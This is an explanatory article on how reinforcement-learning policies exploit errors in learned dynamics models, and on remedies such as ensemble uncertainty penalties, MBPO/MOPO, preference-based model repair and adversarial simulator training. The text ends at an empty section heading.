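# Uncertainty penalties and pessimism against policies that exploit learned dynamics models

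## What does it mean for a policy to exploit a learned dynamics model?

A policy exploits a learned dynamics model when it scores well in the model because of the model's errors and then does worse in reality. This failure, called model exploitation, occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each situation. Real trial and error is slow and can break things, so many systems train the policy inside a learned dynamics model, usually a neural network, which is fitted to recorded experience and predicts what will happen next. The main remedy for exploitation is pessimism, which means valuing a policy below the model's estimate wherever the model may be wrong. The most common form subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward.

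### A robot that has only walked slowly

A policy might control a four-legged robot that has to move fast. Fifty times a second, the policy, usually a neural network, takes in the robot's *state* and outputs an *action*. The state is a list of numbers for the angles and speeds of the robot's joints and the height, tilt and velocity of its body. The action here is a torque for each motor. The robot then moves into a new state, and a *reward* function returns a number, such as the forward speed at that step minus a small penalty for energy use.

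The *discounted return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter, which in this case is 100. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

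Model-free methods learn that policy from real experience alone and need a great deal of it. Model-based methods first fit a dynamics model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, often along with the reward. This step is ordinary supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded next states. The policy can then be trained without the robot. It picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and these two steps repeat to produce a sequence called a *rollout*.

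Now suppose the robot's log contains only slow walking, at around 0.3 meters per second. The model predicts well within that range. It still makes predictions outside the range, but it has no training data there. In the log, leaning forward a little more goes with moving a little faster. The model extends this trend and predicts that a robot pitched far forward and kicking with all four legs at once will travel at 2 meters per second. The log contains no falls, so the model has no basis for predicting one. A policy trained in the model learns this lurching gait, and the real robot falls on its second stride.

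A policy π has a true return η(π) and a return η̂(π) in the model. The two nearly match for slow walking, but η̂ is far above η for the lurch. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe exploitation as this overestimate. An inaccurate model does not always lead to exploitation. If the model predicted a return one tenth too low for every gait, the gait with the highest predicted return would still be the best one. For this reason, the formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) depends on whether the model and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

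### Why optimization finds the errors

Training selects the gait with the highest predicted return, and a gait is more likely to be selected if the model overrates it. The selected gait's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if the model's average estimate across all gaits is about right. If 1,000 gaits would all really move the robot at 0.5 meters per second, and the model's speed estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 meters per second, the best-looking gait will appear to reach about 1.15 meters per second, though it is no faster than the others.

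Policy training searches more thoroughly than that. It follows the gradient of the predicted return through a space of many parameters, and the gradient leads to errors that overestimate the return just as readily as to real improvements. The largest errors also tend to occur where data are scarce. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, point out that the usual remedies for overfitting don't solve this problem. Supervised learning aims for accuracy on inputs like those in the log, but policy optimization shifts the inputs away from them. Engineers normally check a network on data held back from training, but for the walking robot those data are more slow walking, so a model can pass the check perfectly and still be wrong about the lurch.

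If the model underrates a good gait, training steers away from it, so the robot loses an opportunity but nothing goes wrong when it runs. Training favors the gaits that the model overrates, so the robot ends up using those. In an experiment with Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy on a single network. Within each round of policy training, the return predicted by the network went up while the real return went down.

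### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

The problem is older than deep learning. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, simulated a cart that had to move quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. The model was fitted to 50 data points recorded under a simple linear controller that could keep the pole up. A planner that assumed the model was correct succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from farther out, because the best path according to the model strayed far from the data.

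Schneider's alternative planned over the full distribution of next states that the model predicted. Dropping the pole carried a penalty of a million, so even a modest chance of dropping it led the controller to prefer a more cautious plan. Starting from a distance of 17, the new controller never dropped the pole. On the first trial it kept the pole within 0.13 radians of upright and overshot the target instead of braking hard. Two trials later, with the new data added, the total penalty for the maneuver had fallen from 12,393 to 6,270. Schneider took the idea from dual control, an older branch of control theory in which a "cautionary" term accounts for uncertainty about the model.

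*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) calls this fault *model bias*, the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles reality closely enough. Many different functions can fit a small set of observations. A method that commits to one of them makes essentially arbitrary predictions once a rollout leaves the data, and treats those predictions as certain. PILCO instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a distribution over plausible functions, so its predictions become more uncertain where data are scarce. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

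Gaussian processes work poorly with many variables and with abrupt changes, such as when a foot hits the floor. Researchers moved to neural networks, which handle both better, but their extra flexibility gives a policy more errors to exploit. Kurutach and colleagues responded by training an ensemble of networks on the same data, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state. A round of policy training ended once fewer than about 70% of the networks predicted that the policy was still improving. Increasing the number of networks from one to 5, 10 and 20 kept improving the results, most visibly on the harder tasks. Using the mean or median of the networks' predictions worked less well, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, performance dropped late in training. That makes sense, because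 the mean of several models is itself a single model with errors a policy can exploit.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy to play a video game entirely inside a model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. Monsters in the game shoot fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early runs, the policy found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all, or that made a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither is possible in the real game. The policy also had access to the model's internal memory, which made these tricks easier to find.

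Ha and Schmidhuber used a parameter called temperature to control how much randomness the model put into its predictions. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 of a policy that acted at random. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the policy scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in reality. At 1.30, the real score fell to 753, an early hint that making the model too difficult hurts real performance. Scores varied widely across episodes (the standard deviation was 556 steps at the best setting), but the gap between 2,086 and 193 is far too large to be due to chance.

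Papers from these years began to describe the problem as exploitation, something optimization does with the model, rather than as bias, a property of the model itself. By 2019 the term "model exploitation" was common enough that *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) treated exploitation as an established problem and tested for it directly.

### Probabilistic ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

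Most of the work on uncertainty penalties builds on the probabilistic ensemble, a model design from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018).

Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for every component of the next state. The training loss is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. A network lowers its loss by predicting a large variance where outcomes scatter and a small one where they don't. If a robot walks on loose gravel, its foot sometimes slips and sometimes grips after the same action from the same state, and no amount of data will make the outcome predictable. The predicted variance captures this randomness in the environment, which is called *aleatoric uncertainty*.

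The lurch poses a different problem. Its result (a fall) may be perfectly predictable, but the data don't include the lurch. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. A single network's variance output doesn't reliably indicate it. Chua and colleagues note that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values for inputs far from the training data, since training didn't constrain it there.

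The ensemble supplies the missing signal. Each of its networks, five in Chua and colleagues' experiments, trains on its own resampled version of the dataset. Where data are plentiful, the networks have to agree in order to fit them. Elsewhere they are free to extrapolate differently. Suppose that for a step of slow walking they predict forward speeds of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 meters per second, and for a step in the middle of a lurch 0.4, 0.8, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.6. The average for the lurch is 1.4, well above walking speed, but the standard deviation across networks is nearly 0.8. That spread is *ensemble disagreement*. In symbols, if network b predicts mean μ_b and variance σ_b², then

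total variance = average of the σ_b² + variance of the μ_b

where the first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Nothing guarantees that the networks will disagree everywhere they are wrong, so the second term is an estimate and can be too small.

Chua and colleagues planned with their ensemble. At every step, the controller compared candidate action sequences in the model and carried out the first action of the best one. On HalfCheetah, it needed about an eighth as much data as soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong model-free algorithm. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simplest, and single networks that didn't predict variances did worst. The choice of model mattered more than how the planner carried uncertainty forward through a plan.

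### MBPO, the base procedure

Janner and colleagues put the same kind of ensemble to work in training a policy. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization or MBPO, is the starting point for many later methods, including the best-known uncertainty penalties. It belongs to the "Dyna" family, in which a model generates practice data for an otherwise model-free learner. MBPO repeats these steps:

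1. Fit an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks to all the real transitions recorded so far.
2. Let the current policy act in the real environment and add what happens to the record.
3. Pick states at random from the record. From each one, run the policy inside the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step, and store the imagined transitions. In most of the experiments Janner and colleagues ran 400 of these rollouts for every real step.
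4. Update the policy many times, typically 20 to 40 times per real step, using SAC.

Janner and colleagues' pseudocode for MBPO lists only imagined transitions in the last step. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which builds on MBPO, describes the update as using both real and imagined data.

A policy trained on short rollouts can still account for long-term consequences, because SAC also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow each state and action. The critic learns by *bootstrapping*, which means updating the estimated value of one state from the estimated value of the next. (This is unrelated to the bootstrap resampling used to build ensembles.) A five-step rollout can therefore inform decisions whose consequences take a hundred steps to appear, provided the critic is accurate at the states where the rollout stops.

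Keeping k small limits compounding error. The model's first prediction starts from a real state, but each later one starts from the previous prediction, which includes its error. After enough steps, the rollout may be in states no robot could reach. The benchmark tasks last 1,000 steps, so simulating a full episode would chain 1,000 predictions. Starting short rollouts from states throughout the recorded data lets the policy practice every part of the task without a long chain.

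Janner and colleagues derived a bound that shows how steep the problem is. For full-length rollouts,

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C, with C = 2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error per step on the data it was trained on, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both errors are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The dominant term grows with the square of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a largest reward of 1, a model error of 0.01 and no change in the policy, C is 198, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100.

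That bound is too loose to set the rollout length. Taken literally, the corresponding formula for short rollouts is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the data. The error grew more slowly for models with more training data, and when the measured rate is used in the formula, the best k can be a small positive number.

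Their experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, support this. The best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training, but a constant k of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies than shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

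They also checked for exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model with its returns in the environment. The two were highly correlated, and the model tended to underestimate real returns on the other tasks as well. So training in an imperfect model doesn't always lead to exploitation. This was a favorable case, though, because MBPO keeps collecting data with its current policy. If the policy starts to lurch and the robot falls, the fall is added to the training data, and the next model predicts it.

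### When no new data can correct the model

In *offline reinforcement learning*, that correction never happens, because the algorithm gets a fixed dataset and no further contact with the environment until someone deploys the finished policy. This setting is important in driving, healthcare and robotics, where records are plentiful and experiments are expensive or dangerous. Schneider had already considered a version of it, in which managers run a production line conservatively, so its data cover only a small part of what the line could do.

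The walking robot then never gets any data beyond its log of slow walking, so further training leaves the model's mistake about the lurch in place and fits the policy to it more closely. Levine and colleagues explain in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the model's inputs shift away from its training data in two ways, because the new policy takes different actions and those actions lead it into different states. *RENEW* (2026), which tries to repair exploited models using preference judgments, treats exploitation as the form this shift takes in model-based methods, where planning in the model steers the policy toward transitions for which the model is unreliable.

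One way to prevent exploitation is to hold the policy close to the behavior in the dataset, as many model-free offline methods do. This would keep the robot upright but also slow. Yu and colleagues argue that an offline algorithm needs to be able to leave the data, because the recorded behavior is often mediocre and sometimes comes from a different task. They also found that MBPO, with no changes for the offline setting, clearly beat SAC on two offline tasks, even with a single network in place of the ensemble. A model's extrapolations are evidently useful in some cases, and uncertainty penalties are an attempt to separate those cases from the errors a policy would exploit.

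The standard test bed is D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that Fu and colleagues released with the paper *D4RL* (2020). Its scores run on a common scale:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, though scores can fall outside that range. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280 for random and 12,135 for expert, so a return of about 5,930 scores 50.

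*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the datasets that come with each of the main locomotion tasks. The "random" dataset contains data from a random policy. "Medium" comes from a policy whose training stopped early, so it is the closest match to the log of slow walking. "Medium-replay" contains the experience gathered while training a policy up to the medium level, and "medium-expert" is half medium data and half expert data. These tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes motion and contact from hand-written equations. The "real" returns that papers report on these tasks therefore come from another simulator, and the benchmark doesn't measure that simulator's own errors.

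## Can a more accurate model stop exploitation?

More data and longer training can reduce exploitation by lowering the model's prediction error, because smaller errors leave a policy less to gain from them. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on any large enough set of policies, a useful model will put some pair in the wrong order unless its ranking of the whole set exactly matches the true one. The accuracy needed to keep the damage small also rises steeply with how far ahead the policy has to plan.

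### When the model and reality rank policies differently

The theorem is about rankings. With η again for the real return and η̂ for the return in the model, a model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two, π and π′, for which

η(π) > η(π′) and η̂(π′) > η̂(π)

For the walking robot, π could be the slow walk and π′ the lurch.

The theorem excludes two cases. In the first, the model and reality are *equivalent*, meaning they rank every pair of policies the same way. In the second, at least one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return. In all other cases, the model is exploitable if the policy set contains an *open subset*, which requires the set to include some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. This condition holds when the action probabilities can vary freely in every state, but not when the policy set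 is a list of ten fixed gaits.

So a model can't rate a few unequal policies as equal without also ranking some pairs of policies in the wrong order. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the policies whose return is within some margin of the best contain an open subset, however small the margin. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains an open subset.

The proof uses gradients. Suppose a gait has two adjustable settings, forward lean and kick strength. At the current gait, a small unit of extra lean adds 1 to the return both in reality and in the model. A unit of extra kick adds 1 in reality but 2 in the model, so the model has the right sign for both settings. If lean decreases by three units and kick increases by two, the real return changes by −3 + 2 = −1, while the model's changes by −3 + 4 = +1. The model therefore rates the new gait as better than the old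 one when it is actually worse.

Such a step exists wherever the gradients of η and η̂ point in different directions, so avoiding it requires them to point the same way at every policy, though their lengths can differ. In a finite environment, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients align throughout the open subset, they therefore align for all policies, and every pair of policies has the same ranking in the model and in reality. The theorem already excludes this case, in which the two returns are equivalent.

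None of this shows that training will find the bad step. In the example, an algorithm that follows the model's gradient would increase lean by one unit and kick by two, and the real return would rise by 3. Following the model's gradient lowers the real return only where it is more than 90 degrees from the real gradient, which takes a much larger difference between the two, like the one involving the lurch.

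### The link to reward hacking

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In *reward hacking*, a related failure, a policy scores well on an imperfect reward function and badly on the intended one. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved the matching theorem that, on a policy set with an open subset, two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable.

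Their proof doesn't carry over to models. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there times the discounted number of visits, so the return is linear in the reward. Changing the dynamics changes the visits, and the return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The gradient argument doesn't need linearity, so it applies to both rewards and models, with the theorem about rewards as a special case.

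Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Whenever a model ranks two policies backwards, some wrong reward function would also rank them backwards under the real dynamics. But some cases of reward hacking have no counterpart in model exploitation. Suppose the reward depends only on which of two buttons is pressed, and one policy always presses the first button while the other always presses the second. A wrong reward function could rank these policies backwards, but no wrong model could, because the dynamics don't affect the return.

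The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, so it has eight possible policies. Suppose cleaning each room is really worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is imperfect but safe, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

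Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite policy set always has an imperfect but safe reward function of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward toward one that reverses some ranking. With finitely many policies, some pair must become tied before any pair is reversed. Stopping at that tie gives a reward function that no longer distinguishes two policies the true reward ranks differently, but reverses no ranking.

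Unlike reward functions, dynamics models come with no guarantee that an imperfect but safe one exists. Rewards can be any numbers, but transition probabilities can't be negative and must sum to 1, and some rankings of policies don't depend on them at all. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has two states, each with one correct action that earns a reward of 1. One policy takes the correct action in both states, another in neither, and a third in only the first state. Under any dynamics, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between. No change to the model can make two of these policies tie, so no imperfect model is safe in this example.

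An engineer who uses a model to choose among ten fixed gaits therefore has no general theorem to rely on. Finite policy sets aren't always exploitable, though. In the counterexample, no model can be exploited because every model ranks the three policies correctly. Which finite sets allow a safe, imperfect model is an open question.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a graded version of exploitability. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses the order of two policies and the gap between them is larger than ε both in reality and in the model. Under this definition, accuracy does give some protection against exploitation.

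Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error over all states and actions, measured as the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result from 2002, bounds how far the model can misjudge any policy's return. When the reward function is known, the classic version is

|η(π) − η̂(π)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

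Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates how errors compound. The classic proof adds a fresh error of δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, that would make the predicted distribution 200% wrong after 200 steps, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap, so after 200 steps at least 13% of it remains. Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), their bound is

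|η(π) − η̂(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

and no smaller bound holds in general.

If a model reverses two policies by more than ε, it must misjudge at least one of them by more than ε. Setting the tight bound equal to ε and solving for h therefore gives the longest effective horizon at which the model is guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a model error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the reward for one perfect step, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler rule, h < √(ε/δ), gives 10.

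Most methods in this field use discount factors closer to 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100. At that horizon, the square-root rule allows reversals of up to δh² = 100, the whole range of possible returns. The exact formula allows about 50. Reducing that to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0001, a hundredth of its original value.

A version of the walking robot shows that the figure of 50 is attainable. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and can't get up after a fall. One gait never falls, and the other falls with a probability of 1% at each step. The model swaps these two probabilities, so its error is 0.01 for each gait. Over an effective horizon of 100, the gait with the higher predicted return has a real return of about 50, while the other has a real return of 100. The proof that the safe horizon is tight uses a two-state example with this structure.

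Short horizons may help explain why some planners don't seem to exploit their models' errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans by adjusting action sequences along the model's gradient, which should make it prone to exploitation, but its predicted and actual returns were close on the Acrobot Swingup task. The paper attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which lets the planner correct for the model's mistakes.

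The theory covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, while robots have continuous ones. The bound can also be much larger than the reversals that actually occur. In the paper's examples, which include two exploitable models with γ = 0.9, the largest reversal was 0.66 for one model, where the bound allowed 8.79, and 4.35 for the other, where it allowed 8.52.

The formula's most serious practical limit is that δ is a worst-case error. The model of slow walking predicts with certainty that the lurch works when the robot is certain to fall, so δ is 1 no matter how good the other predictions are, and the safe horizon at ε = 1 shrinks to two steps. Total variation distance also doesn't account for how close a wrong prediction is, so a model that predicts a speed of exactly 0.300 meters per second when the true speed is exactly 0.301 has an error of 1. The formula is therefore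 better for explaining how error and horizon interact than for setting γ for a real robot.

### Lower average error can leave the plans no better

Engineers can't measure the worst-case error, so they usually track the average error of one-step predictions on recorded data. Two experiments from 2026 show that this average can be only loosely related to performance.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a pretrained world model that predicts an abstract encoding of the next image. After each of five passes through the data, they measured the model's prediction error and how often a planner using it pushed a block to a goal. The first pass cut the error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90% to 94.4%. The next four cut the error by a further 11%, but the success rate hardly changed. Across the 15 checkpoints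 from the first pass onward (five from each of three training runs), the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

The task was hard enough to show an improvement. When the block started in a part of the workspace with little training data, success rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass and then stopped improving. On a navigation task, a 93% cut in prediction error brought no detectable gain. Each evaluation used only 50 trajectories, so a gain of less than about 4 percentage points could have gone undetected, but a large one would have shown up.

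Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested models that a large language model writes as computer programs. Each program encodes the rules of a game, and a planner uses it to search for good moves. The usual check is whether the program predicts every transition in a sample of randomly played games. Aguilar Martín left out one rule of a small board game, a tiebreak based on each side's remaining material. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games played by a competent planner.

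The program without the rule passed the check with 100% accuracy and was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited, but the planner scored 40% against an opponent that used the true rules, compared with 49.5% for an even match. A random game has a 2.5% chance of showing the rule, so the chance that N games all miss it is (1 − 0.025)^N, which is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. More examples didn't fix the program, because the language model encoded the rules it was given and failed to infer the missing one.

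Both results fit what *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues, that raising a model's average accuracy doesn't prevent exploitation at the particular points an optimizer seeks out. That suggests focusing on the errors that affect decisions, which two other 2026 projects try to do in different ways.

### Repairing the model with human preferences

*RENEW* concentrates on the transitions where the model is most uncertain. An annotator looks at two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. The reasoning is that people who couldn't demonstrate a task can still see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall. The question has to be about realism because an annotator who judged success might prefer a rollout in which the agent reaches a maze's exit by walking through a wall, and that label would reinforce the model's error.

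The labels train the dynamics model directly. If the model assigns probabilities p(A) and p(B) to two transitions, the method takes the chance that an annotator prefers A to be

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(log p(A) − log p(B)))

and adjusts the model to make the actual labels more likely. This raises the probability of realistic transitions relative to unrealistic ones. To choose what to ask about, RENEW measures the disagreement in an ensemble of three models and samples starting states in proportion to it. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again.

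A preference carries much less information than a recorded transition. When the models learned from scratch, without the targeting, they needed about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 real transitions. Repairing a pretrained model was far cheaper. In mazes of four sizes, each network first trained on 500 transitions and then on 1,600 preference labels:

| Maze size | Correct transitions before repair | After untargeted labels | After RENEW |
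|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW's labels improved the pretrained model, while untargeted labels made it worse. RENEW's advantage was less consistent on two simple control tasks with continuous states. With the better of the two settings tested, untargeted labels gave lower error on both tasks, perhaps because ensemble disagreement is a noisier indicator of error in continuous spaces.

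These experiments don't show that RENEW stops exploitation. The labels came from a program that knew the true next state, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would do. More importantly, nobody trained a policy in the repaired models. A 20×20 maze model that gets 5% of transitions wrong may still contain a gap in a wall, and a planner searching for the shortest route is likely to use that gap if it shortens the path.

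### Training the simulator against a policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, look for harmful errors by training a policy to find them. They treat model learning as a game between two players. One picks the policy whose return the model misjudges most, and the other adjusts the model to shrink that gap:

minimize over models the maximum over policies of |η(π) − η̂(π)|

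Searching all policies for the worst gap takes too much computation, so Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This problem keeps the environment's real dynamics, but the reward at each step is the model's prediction error. A policy with a high return in this "Error-MDP" repeatedly reaches situations that the model predicts badly. They prove that the worst gap in the original game is at most a constant times the highest return in the Error-MDP. The constant is larger when small changes in state have large effects on the return.

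In practice, three networks train together. A critic learns to tell real next states from predicted ones, which gives an estimate of the model's error. The model learns to make predictions that the critic can't tell apart from real outcomes. The data-collection policy acts in the real environment and learns to go where the estimated error is high. Its experience becomes the next batch of training data. This adversarial training aims to make the model accurate, whereas some offline methods use a similar game to make the model pessimistic.

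Dann and colleagues first tested prediction error on five simulated control tasks. The initial data underrepresented the difficult parts of the dynamics, such as foot contacts and joint limits. In those regions, their method's error was lower than a conventionally trained model's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On Pendulum, the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error, which is the usual measure, rose from 0.055 to 0.076. However, the conventional model trained only on the initial data, while the new method could also sample from the difficult regions, so some of the gain must come from better data.

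The second experiment tests exploitation more directly. Each method learned its model from a million steps in the "real" environment, again a MuJoCo simulation. A new policy then trained entirely inside the finished model, with no penalty or other form of pessimism. Policies trained in the new method's models came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target. Policies trained in the baseline's models failed on all but the balancing task.

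The baseline collected its data with a policy that sought reward instead of errors, and it used the conventional training loss. Dann and colleagues credit the data collection for the difference, but the experiment changed both the data collection and the loss. Still, it shows that a policy trained in a learned model without pessimism can perform well in the target environment, at least on small tasks with a lot of new data.

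That need for new data is the main obstacle to wider use. A million steps is more than three times what MBPO used on Ant, a harder task, although a finished simulator can be reused for many policies. The method also improves the model by deliberately making it fail, which would mean real falls for the walking robot. An offline algorithm can't run that test, so it has to determine how much to rely on the model's predictions without it.

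## How does an uncertainty penalty protect real performance?

An uncertainty penalty lowers the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong. If the penalty always covers the model's error, no policy can look better in the penalized model than it is in reality, which removes the incentive to exploit the model. Yu and colleagues proved this for MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), their adaptation of MBPO to fixed datasets. The proof needs an upper limit on the model's error at every state and action. An offline algorithm doesn't have this limit, so the version they tested uses a rough substitute.

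### From prediction errors to a lower bound

The proof first traces the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return back to individual predictions. Let W_j be the walking robot's average return over rollouts that follow the model for the first j steps and real physics after that. Then W₀ is the real return η(π), and W_j approaches the model's return η̂(π) as j grows.

Going from W_j to W_{j+1} changes the source of a single next state, from reality to the model. Everything before that state is the same. After it, both rollouts continue in reality, so what matters is how much real return the policy can still collect from the state it has landed in. If V(s′) is the real return from state s′, the effect of that one prediction is

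G(s, a) = average V(s′) over the model's predictions − average V(s′) over the real outcomes

Adding up the changes for every j gives the *telescoping lemma*:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ × (sum over steps t of γᵗ × average G(s_t, a_t))

where the averages are over the policy's rollouts in the model. Suppose the model predicts that a lurching robot will land upright, in a state worth 60, when it will really be on the floor, in a state worth 0. Then G is 60 for that step. If the model gets the speed of a slow walk slightly wrong, G is close to 0, because the robot can earn about as much from either state.

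The lemma is exact however inaccurate the model's dynamics are, assuming only that the model and the real environment have the same reward function and starting states. But V depends on the real dynamics, so an offline algorithm can't calculate G and needs an upper bound on it.

If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, then V lies between −r_max/(1−γ) and r_max/(1−γ). Writing c for r_max/(1−γ), this gives

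|G(s, a)| ≤ c × d(s, a)

where d measures how far apart the predicted and real distributions of the next state are. It is the largest difference that any function with values between −1 and 1 can have between its averages under the two distributions. This is twice the total variation distance used earlier, so its maximum is 2. The inequality makes almost no assumptions about the task, but it treats every prediction error as if it did the most damage possible.

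Yu and colleagues also give a version that accounts for the size of an error. If V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, and both the model and reality are deterministic, then |G| is at most L times the distance between the predicted and the real next state. A prediction of 0.300 meters per second when the truth is 0.301 would then count as a tiny error. But L is a property of the real V and generally can't be checked in the offline setting, so Yu and colleagues prefer the version with c.

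The strongest assumption comes next. The proof needs an *admissible error estimator*, a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as d(s, a) for every state and action, including those far from the data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such a function an error oracle. With one in hand, MOPO sets λ = γc and trains on the penalized reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

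Let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along the policy's rollouts in the model. The policy's return in the penalized model is then η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε_u(π), and the telescoping lemma gives

η(π) ≥ η̃(π)

This is consistent with the theorem that nearly every imperfect model ranks some policies backwards. The penalized model can't overrate a policy, but it still ranks some backwards because it underrates policies with high uncertainty.

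### What the guarantee says about the trained policy

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest return in the penalized model. For any other policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε_u(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε_u(π)

The first inequality is the lower bound just derived. The next holds because π̂ is the best policy in the penalized model, which assumes that training actually finds it. The last holds because the model may underrate π by as much as λε_u(π), so the uncertainty counts twice. Since this is true of every π, Yu and colleagues' main theorem is

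η(π̂) ≥ sup over π of [η(π) − 2λε_u(π)]

where "sup" means the highest value that any policy reaches.

The policy that collected the data should have a small ε_u, because the model learned from the states that policy visits. The theorem therefore implies that the walking robot will do about as well as its recorded slow walk, or better. Suppose a brisk trot would earn 10 more than the slow walk in the real environment, and 2λε_u is 4 for the trot. The trained policy must then earn at least 6 more than the slow walk, whether or not it trots. A sprint that would earn 30 more but has a 2λε_u of 50 adds nothing to the guarantee. MOPO can move beyond the recorded behavior when the likely gain outweighs the risk.

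### An example with two routes

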